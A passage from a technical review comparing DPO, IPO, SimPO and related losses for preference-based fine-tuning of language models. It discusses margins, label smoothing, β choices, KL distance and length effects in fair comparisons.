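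|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| DPO with label smoothing | Yes | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | Yes | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| SimPO | No | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | Yes | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

DPO beat IPO on all three models by 0.9 to 1.6 points. IPO was no better than supervised fine-tuning on two of them. Label smoothing lowered DPO's scores by about 1 point but raised SimPO's by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points, with p-values of 0.36, 0.047 and 0.013. Xu and colleagues suggest that smoothing hurts DPO because the reference model already limits its margins. That explanation contradicts their measurements, in which DPO's margins grew very large despite the reference model.

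The comparison used default hyperparameters for the existing methods, so IPO might improve with a different target margin. The target of 5 nats may have kept the trained model too close to the starting model. Even so, a finite best margin had no consistent effect in this comparison.

Other comparisons also lack a clear winner. *ConfPO* (2025) reports that SimPO, which has no finite best margin, improves on DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, while IPO, SLiC and several other variants show no consistent advantage over DPO. In the reward-model experiments by Hong and colleagues, a hinge loss beat the plain logistic loss in only 5 of 16 comparisons.

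### The case for the logistic loss

The logistic loss has a statistical justification even if training doesn't reach its minimum. Wills and colleagues apply a standard result to DPO's preference accuracy, the share of preferences that agree with the sign of h. If the average logistic loss over the population of comparisons is within ε of its lowest possible value, this accuracy is within √(2ε) of the best achievable. With ε = 0.005, for example, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points. A model with finite margins can therefore have close to optimal accuracy even if the margins that minimize the loss are infinite.

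The squared loss also has its minimum on the correct side of zero, so it can recover the same preferences as the logistic loss. But the two losses rely on different assumptions to recover reward differences from the size of the margin. The logistic loss assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, while the squared loss assumes that the preference probability is a linear function of the reward difference, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic.

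Another advantage of the logistic loss is that its gradient shrinks on easy pairs, so training concentrates on pairs the model hasn't learned. IPO instead pulls the margins of easy pairs back toward a target, which can slow learning on harder ones.

Concentrating on hard pairs has drawbacks, partly because some pairs are hard only in the sense that their labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues also show that the gradients of hard pairs can reduce the margins of easy pairs that share parameters with them. They tested a version of DPO that multiplies the rejected term by a factor f, as in DPO-Shift, and measured accuracy on 50 hard examples from a maths dataset. Accuracy was 91% at f = 0.25, 97% at 0.5 and 87% at 0.75. With ordinary DPO, where f = 1, it ranged from 82% to 98% across three seeds. That range covers nearly all the other results, so the drop at 0.75 may be chance. Chen and colleagues'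 results show that concentrating on hard pairs doesn't guarantee success with them either.

Continued training may also improve generalization by moving the weights towards the maximum-margin separator, and longer training reduced validation errors in Soudry and colleagues' image classifier. It is uncertain how much this helps DPO, because a short run may end far from that separator, and a model that ranks new pairs well may still write poor text.

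### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Using the same β for two losses doesn't make a comparison fair, partly because researchers define the squared loss differently. The IPO loss of Azar and colleagues has a target gap of 1/(2β), while the squared losses of Rafailov and colleagues and of Agarwal and colleagues have a target of 1/β. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses the same target as Azar and colleagues but multiplies the gap by β before squaring, which scales the gradient by β², making it 100 times smaller at β = 0.1. This changes the effective learning rate under plain gradient descent but has little effect under Adam.

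Tuning β separately for each loss is better, but the comparison then depends on the range searched. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) searches β from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and from 0.01 to 1 for IPO, which gives IPO targets from 50 down to 0.5 nats. The best learning rate can also differ between losses. Rafailov and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all three losses, which removes one difference between the runs but may suit some losses better than others.

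Length can distort the results because judges often prefer longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues repeated their DPO runs on the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty. Quality still declined at high KL divergence, so length doesn't fully explain the decline.

Distance from the reference model is the hardest factor to control, because limiting the margin usually limits the distance too. A fair test would compare losses at the same KL divergence, measured on the models' own responses. The table shows how the main studies handled β, distance and length.

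| Study | Choice of β | Distance from the reference model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Seven values per loss | Quality plotted against KL | Separate test with a length penalty |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Tuned per loss, three values | Not matched, with final gaps of 73 and 4.7 nats | Judge considered conciseness |
| Pipano and colleagues | 0.01 for all, a standard value for DPO | Not matched | Length-controlled scores after one epoch only |
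| Xu and colleagues | Default values | Not matched | Benchmark without a judge model |

Only the study by Rafailov and colleagues allows a comparison of bounded and logistic losses at the same KL divergence. It used 256 prompts per evaluation, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Differences of a few points between the losses could therefore be due to chance.
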